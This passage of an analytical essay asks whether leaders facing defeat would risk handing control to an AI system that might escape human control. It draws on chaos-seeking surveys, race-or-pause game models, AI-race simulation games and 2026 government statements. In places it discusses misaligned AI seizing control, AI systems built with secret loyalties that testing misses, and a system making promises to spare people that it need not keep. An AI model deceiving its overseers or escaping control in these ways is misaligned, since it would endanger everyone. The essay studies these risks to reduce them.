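The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, averaging about 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. The Rebuilders mildly favored tearing down political and social institutions, but they firmly rejected destroying beautiful things and did not enjoy disasters abroad. The Medium Chaos group answered near the middle throughout, and its American and British members tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

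That admission raises doubts about the High Chaos group too, since anyone who ticked "agree" for every statement would land in it. Petersen and colleagues tested this by adding two statements worded the other way round to their own surveys, and the spread of scores hardly changed. Careless agreement is therefore probably not the main explanation, but some people may have been joking, and very few of those who say they want society to burn act on it.

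The link between lost status and the need for chaos is the most relevant to doomed leaders. Petersen and colleagues asked more than two thousand Americans about four grievances. The feeling that one's own deserved place in society was being taken away was the most closely tied to the need for chaos, ahead of being held back from rising and worries about the position of one's group. In another of their surveys, people willing to take big risks for status had a stronger need for chaos if they felt lonely or low in the social order. Among people who felt they were at the top, willingness to take such risks made no difference to the need for chaos.

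A ruler about to lose everything therefore closely fits the profile of someone who wants chaos, while an ambitious ruler who is secure in power should have no special desire for it. But these surveys measured loss of status and the desire for destruction at the same time, so they can't show that the first causes the second. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, also found no significant link between the need for chaos and how high people placed themselves in society, so feeling robbed of a position may matter more than having a low one.

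Many high scorers want to gain something from the chaos. According to Petersen and colleagues, they "are not idealists" and mostly seek the respect they think they deserve. Arceneaux and colleagues likewise describe the High Chaos group as nihilists looking out for themselves, but suggest that the Rebuilders may want better institutions. Neither those who want status nor those who want to rebuild would gain from extinction, because both need other people. A leader with such motives might still take the AI gamble out of ambition, but a clear view of the danger could deter him, whereas it would not deter a leader who wanted everyone to die with him.

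### Whether losses make high scorers more reckless

Fitz and colleagues tested how people with a strong need for chaos respond to losses. They ran two experiments with about 5,700 American adults in total in 2023, during disputes in Congress over the debt ceiling and a government shutdown. Participants imagined that 6 million jobs were at stake and chose between two deals. One was certain to save 2 million jobs. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 6 million and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Half the participants read the same deals described as losses, so the certain deal meant losing 4 million jobs.

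Most people played safe when the deals were about jobs preserved, but about 60 percent gambled when they were about jobs lost, which is a familiar pattern in psychology. The people with the highest need for chaos did the reverse, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to gamble when the choice was about losses than when it was about gains.

Describing a choice as a loss did not make the angriest people more reckless. People with little or no need for chaos gambled to avoid a loss, which is a reason to worry about ordinary leaders. However, very few participants scored high enough to show the reversed pattern. The experiment is also a poor test of spite, because both deals would eliminate 4 million jobs on average, so someone who wanted as many people as possible to suffer would have had no clear reason to prefer either. Nor did any of the participants stand to lose power or their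 lives.

### How leaders may differ from ordinary people

Rulers are not a random sample of the public, because they have usually wanted power badly and beaten rivals to get it. Jeon and Mago cite a study linking destruction in these games to the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and two others in which more entrepreneurial people destroyed more. If the same traits help people gain power, spite could be more common among rulers than among students.

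But the evidence on personality is mixed, according to the review. In one study, extraverts destroyed less, and extraversion presumably helps in politics. In another, a taste for risky lotteries was unrelated to destruction. Spite also hurts a politician's chances of rising, because harming people for no benefit makes enemies and loses allies. Competition for power probably selects for ambition much more strongly than for spite.

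Direct measurements of spite in rulers are scarce because rulers rarely complete psychological questionnaires. Harden's estimates for American presidents cover narcissism rather than spite. Biographies help only a little, since biographers tend to look for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things. Even for Hitler in 1945, the evidence that he wanted to punish his own people comes mostly from Speer.

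The share of doomed leaders who would welcome a catastrophe that killed everyone depends heavily on how likely such people are to gain power and cling to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a hundred would welcome such a catastrophe, and that these people are five times as likely as others to become rulers. They would make up about 5 percent of rulers. If they were also three times as likely to cling to power until the final week, they would make up about 13 percent of doomed leaders. If their cruelty instead made them half as likely to become rulers, and they were no more likely to cling to power, the share would be about half a percent. The evidence does not show which case is closer to the truth.

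Even a small share of spiteful leaders would be dangerous. In ArcheAge, each of the 334 killers could attack only a few players at a time, and in Tilburg nobody could destroy more than 80 cents in a round. When everyone's power is limited like this, the amount of harm depends largely on the behaviour of the majority. An AI system that could cause a global catastrophe would remove that limit. Suppose that over the coming decades twenty doomed leaders had such a system, and that each independently had a 1 percent chance of being spiteful enough to want that outcome. The chance that at least one of them did would be about 18 percent. At 13 percent each, it would be about 94 percent. One such leader might be enough to cause the catastrophe if his system worked and his subordinates obeyed, even if the other nineteen showed restraint.

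## Whether concern for others would stop an AI gamble

A leader who wanted everyone to die with him would have no reason to refuse the AI gamble, but such leaders are probably a small minority. The others each care about something that a catastrophe could take away. Whether they would refuse the gamble depends on how much they care and also on what they believe about the AI system, the enemy and the consequences of losing.

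### Why a leader might refuse

A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy a leader's heirs, nation, cause and reputation together. Past rulers who chose destruction could usually expect something to outlast it. Castro was prepared to lose Cuba in a nuclear war because he hoped the Soviet Union and its cause would survive. Hitler, if Speer reported him correctly, thought the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. A leader who understood what a misaligned AI might do could not think this way, since no ally or stronger nation would be left.

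A leader's concerns for his family, his country and his reputation would add up, because an AI catastrophe gives him reason to refuse on all three counts. Nicholas II, by contrast, had to choose between his son and his dynasty. Suppose a gamble offers a president a 30 percent chance of rescue and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and he refuses only if he values what will survive his defeat at more than three times his own life. If he values his grandchildren at 1.5 times his life, his country at 1 times and his good name at 0.75 times, no single concern is enough. Together they come to 3.25, so he refuses, provided he expects all three to survive his defeat.

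*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how devices built into AI chips could help enforce treaties, lends this some support. Its appendix models two powers deciding whether to keep an agreement on AI, and for simplicity it treats defeat by the rival as being as bad as a catastrophe. The paper calls this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered than suffer a catastrophe. This assumption is sensible, but the paper offers no evidence for it.

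The same preference can make a leader who is not yet doomed more reckless. In the paper's main example, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and a race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If losing the race and being conquered is worth nothing, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If that outcome is worth 0.5, the threshold falls to 61 percent, because the state has less to fear from losing. A doomed leader, by contrast, has already lost, so gambling adds only a chance of rescue and a risk of something worse.

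### When a state that is behind still races

Roussel and colleagues worked out when it would serve a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. In their game, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. A state that wins after pausing keeps control.

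The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that typical forecasts put the chance of human extinction at around 5 percent. But in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, and the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent in an earlier survey.

Four quantities determine what each state does. The winner's advantage, *W*, measures how much the loser misses out on, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). *C* measures how bad a catastrophic loss of control would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. The capability gap is the front-runner's lead. The fourth, *σ*, is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and a lead counts for less when uncertainty is high.

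If the front-runner pauses, the state that is behind (the laggard) also pauses only if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *P* − 1,

where *P* is the front-runner's chance of winning if both pause. The first factor compares what the laggard stands to lose by coming second with the risk it takes by racing. The second reflects how much speed it gains by racing, and the third how far behind it is. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

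| Capability gap | *W* | *σ* | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses | Its chance if it races | It races unless *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 12% | 38% | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12% | 38% | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 27% | 44% | 1.6 |

Falling behind makes a state harder to deter. In the second row, the laggard triples its chance of winning by racing, so deterring it takes a much worse catastrophe than if the two states were level. The front-runner in that row would pause once *C* passed about 1.4, even if the laggard were racing. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This becomes less likely if losing is less bad (the third row) or if nobody is sure that the race can be won (the fourth).

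The laggard has far less reason to pause if it thinks the front-runner is racing too. Pausing would then cut its chance of a safe victory from about 10 percent to 3, but would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 14.6, because the front-runner would almost certainly win and would be taking the same risk. The laggard would pause only if *C* were above 16.

If the winner takes everything, then for a doomed leader with no particular ambition or spite, *C* is the value of what would survive his defeat divided by the value of his own life, which is the *R* of the earlier model. A president with an *R* of 2 would race in the second case. His country, if it could be said to have preferences, might value its survival ten times as much as any victory and would pause. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational player, which they list as a limitation because politicians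 also compete for power within the state. Even if they are right that a moratorium serves states' interests, we still do not know what a particular ruler would do in his last month.

### Why a leader might gamble anyway

A leader may not believe the danger is real. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, whereas every ruler knows what happens to overthrown rulers. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have come to act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far. The researchers expect apparent success in controlling AI to cause the same complacency. A president whose AI system has run his army's supply lines for two years without trouble may wrongly take this as good evidence that the system would obey him if it commanded the army.

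He may also believe in the danger but give it too little weight, because his execution is near and certain while a catastrophe is uncertain and perhaps years away. Suppose his *R* is 5, enough to make him refuse at the usual odds, but he counts a loss ten years away at half its value. His *R* then drops to 2.5 and he gambles. Discounting the loss is partly reasonable, since his grandchildren would have had ten more years of life. But it fits poorly with caring about them, because most of their lives would come after those ten years.

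A leader might also believe that defeat would end everything he values. Wartime governments often tell their people that the enemy means to exterminate them. Some leaders come to believe this propaganda, and occasionally it is true. The leader of a persecuted minority that suffered a massacre within living memory would need very strong evidence before he trusted the victors with his people.

Finally, a general or engineer who wants to use the system, or the system itself, may promise him that what he loves will be safe. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the AI would spare his family and his people even if it seized control, the *R* he needs to refuse rises from 3 to 15. He should find such a promise almost worthless, because a misaligned system would have reason to make it whether or not it meant to keep it, and he would need the promise only once he could no longer enforce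 it.

An enemy's promise has a similar weakness, but a leader can guard against it by sending his family to a neutral country before he surrenders. An AI that had escaped control everywhere could reach them in any country.

### Pressure to use AI in smaller wars

The leaders most likely to face ruin govern weak states or fight in civil wars, but most research on AI and war is about the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues looked at the neglected cases, including wars between smaller states, civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving armed groups. They suggest three ways such wars could make a loss of control more likely or more harmful.

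The first is haste, because if making a system safe takes time or reduces performance, people who are short of both may accept a less safe one. The second is that war depletes governments. A state that has lost many administrators and officers may use AI to replace them in intelligence, planning and command, which gives a misaligned system more information and more freedom to act. The third is that problems are harder to find and fix in a war zone. Outsiders may not see that a system is misbehaving, or may see the damage but be unable to tell what caused it. Even if they know, there may be nobody with the authority or physical access to shut the system down.

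Kempkey and colleagues also set out the opposite hypothesis, that commanders who fear an unreliable weapon prefer slower systems they understand. And if developers learn to make AI safe without making it slower or weaker, people in a hurry will have no reason to choose the dangerous version. One of the paper's main open questions is which effect is stronger.

Each hypothesis could be right at a different stage of a war. Early on, a commander expects to answer for failures and has a working alternative. By the last month, the alternative has usually failed, and a commander who dies won't be held responsible. Even then, a commander would want a system that follows orders, since one that ignores him is unlikely to save him.

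Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of the three hypotheses they examine, and they decline to estimate it numerically because doing so would be falsely precise. The hypothesis also depends on whether weaker states and armed groups get hold of AI capable enough to escape control.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

A leader who wants to hand his forces to an AI system today would need many people's help. Engineers would have to connect the system, and officers would have to give it their codes. Most of them can expect to live through the defeat, so they have more reason than he does to refuse, much as Speer and many lesser officials obstructed Hitler's demolition orders. Suppose five people must cooperate and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 67 percent, but it falls to 20 percent if AI systems already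 do the work of four of them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a small group seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, which has always been necessary. They describe three dangers. Leaders of a government or an army could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The people who build such systems could give them secret loyalties that testing fails to detect. A few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and attack.

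A perfectly loyal AI staff would not cause the catastrophe that a misaligned one might, but it could still do terrible harm under a doomed leader. If Hitler had given his orders of March 1945 to such a staff, nobody would have thrown the explosives down mine shafts to prevent the demolitions. A leader who gave the same posts to misaligned systems would have dismissed the people most likely to notice that something was wrong.

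A government may also decide to trust AI long before its leader is doomed. It could give AI one post at a time, in years when this looks like ordinary modernization. By the time the capital is about to fall, the president might have only one restriction on AI left to lift.

Even a selfish leader has some reason to worry about an AI system's secret loyalties, since a system bought from a foreign supplier might hand him over to his enemies. But this risk would make him cautious only if he suspected it, and he would have no grounds to suspect a well-hidden loyalty.

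Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build rules against misuse into AI systems and to check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. An AI system trained to refuse certain orders could do part of what Speer did. But the leader, or a technician who works for him, may be able to remove the training or switch to a system without it.

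Rules built into the chips would be harder to remove. *International Security Applications* compares two kinds of treaty. If a treaty relies on inspection alone, each state still has large numbers of unrestricted chips and can turn them to forbidden uses the day it abandons the agreement. If the chips themselves block forbidden uses, a state that abandons the agreement still can't use them that way unless its engineers find a way around the mechanism. A doomed leader would not mind breaking a treaty, so only the second kind would be much of an obstacle to him. However, no such treaty exists, and it would not cover older chips.

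### Players who fall behind in simulation games

Experimenters can't put anyone in a doomed leader's position, but they can ask people to play governments in a race to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies. The sessions ran from 2020 to 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total. When a team develops the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll determines whether that AI is safe.

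In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the front-runner to stop it from succeeding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these players "bad losers". In a typical case, the Chinese government and Tencent launched a joint cyberattack on the American company Alphabet to halt its research or steal the results. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers and safety research and gave everyone a reason to switch on whatever AI systems they had.

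Negotiations late in the game also usually failed. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it was keeping its word, and usually at least one was not. Although the game exists partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, companies close to the goal often ignored safety until the very end and then hurried to make up for it.

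An attack on the front-runner differs from an AI gamble, though, because it is meant to keep someone else from switching on an AI. Attackers sometimes acted because they thought the front-runner was neglecting safety. Teams that raced ahead without adequate precautions came closer to gambling, but many of them were winning.

The players also risked neither their own lives nor the lives of any real children, so the game can't show how people trade their own lives against everyone else's. Players know when the last turn is coming, and they may choose a bold ending simply because it is more fun than a cautious one. American participants also had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and it must be much harder to play a dictator who expects to be executed.

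The evidence is informal. It consists of what three experienced facilitators remembered of 43 games, helped by written records for 17 of them. They could easily have remembered the dramatic endings best.

The facilitators' own change of mind may be the most useful result. Over the years, they came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that lets both democratic and undemocratic governments keep running their own countries, whoever gets to advanced AI first. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such a guarantee lowers the winner's advantage and so makes the laggard easier to restrain. It would help less with a leader whom the other side is fighting to remove. For example, Brazil was willing to let Paraguay survive, but only if López left.

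### What governments said about AI catastrophe in 2026

Concern for others restrains a leader only if he thinks they are in danger, so it matters whether governments believe the warnings about AI. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly do. They cite a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks, which 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded soon afterwards. However, signing a declaration is easy, and governments can change their minds.

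In September 2026, after two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that the technology could lead to human extinction, President Donald Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was needed but worried about giving up America's lead over China, and said that winning would help to deal with the risks.

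The idea that victory makes AI safe would be especially dangerous if a losing leader believed it. That leader would expect defeat to make AI unsafe, so fear of a catastrophe would become one more reason to gamble.

Trump sounded different in November. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published account of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

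Chinese officials have been more open about the danger. Policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks when the Anthropic researchers' warnings reached China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) mentions an official warning, in a safety framework, that AI may begin to speed up its own progress.

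In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that if AI rapidly improved itself, it could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, the kind most likely to be beyond anyone's control.

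The idea has reached the top of both governments, which is some progress since the years when most officials would have thought it science fiction. But these statements come from secure leaders of the two strongest countries, who lose nothing by making them. The rulers most likely to face the choice are elsewhere, and their beliefs are largely unknown. If the warnings came from the government that was defeating him, such a ruler might take them for a trick to stop him from using his last weapon.

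### Which concerns are likeliest to restrain

Love for particular living people, especially children and grandchildren, is probably the concern most likely to stop a leader from taking an AI gamble. It is common among people of every political view, and it can change decisions even when the danger is slight, as the votes of congressmen with draft-age sons suggest. It restrains a leader if he believes the victors will let his family live, but if he expects his family to die with him, it makes him more likely to gamble.

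Patriotism should restrain a leader who knows from history that nearly every defeated country has continued to exist. It won't restrain a leader who can't imagine the nation without himself or who expects a massacre. Many leaders have also prolonged losing wars though their people suffered for it, so patriotism is less dependable than love of family.

Concern for humanity is more dependable than either in one respect, because it can become a reason to gamble only if a ruler believes the enemy will cause an AI catastrophe of his own. But there is little sign that rulers care about humanity enough to die for it.

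The wish to be remembered restrains leaders who would rather be remembered badly than not at all, because an AI gamble could leave no one to remember them. But the vainest leaders are the least likely to see that danger clearly.

Concern for an ideology or a dynasty seems the weakest restraint on a gamble, because defeat often threatens the ideology or dynasty itself. It can still restrain a leader who expects them to recover. A revolutionary with followers in twenty countries can expect his cause to outlast his defeat at home, and Hirohito gave up the war once he thought the throne would survive.

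Whatever a leader cares about, he is most likely to refuse the gamble if he believes four things: that the AI might escape control, that what he loves will survive his defeat, that the AI would not spare it, and that the enemy is not about to take the same risk. If he had an 80 percent chance of holding each belief, independently of the others, the chance of his holding all four would be only about 41 percent. Very strong concern for others can make up for some doubt that the AI might escape, but not for a firm belief that his family will be shot. His enemies can weaken that belief by letting the family leave for a neutral country while he is still deciding.
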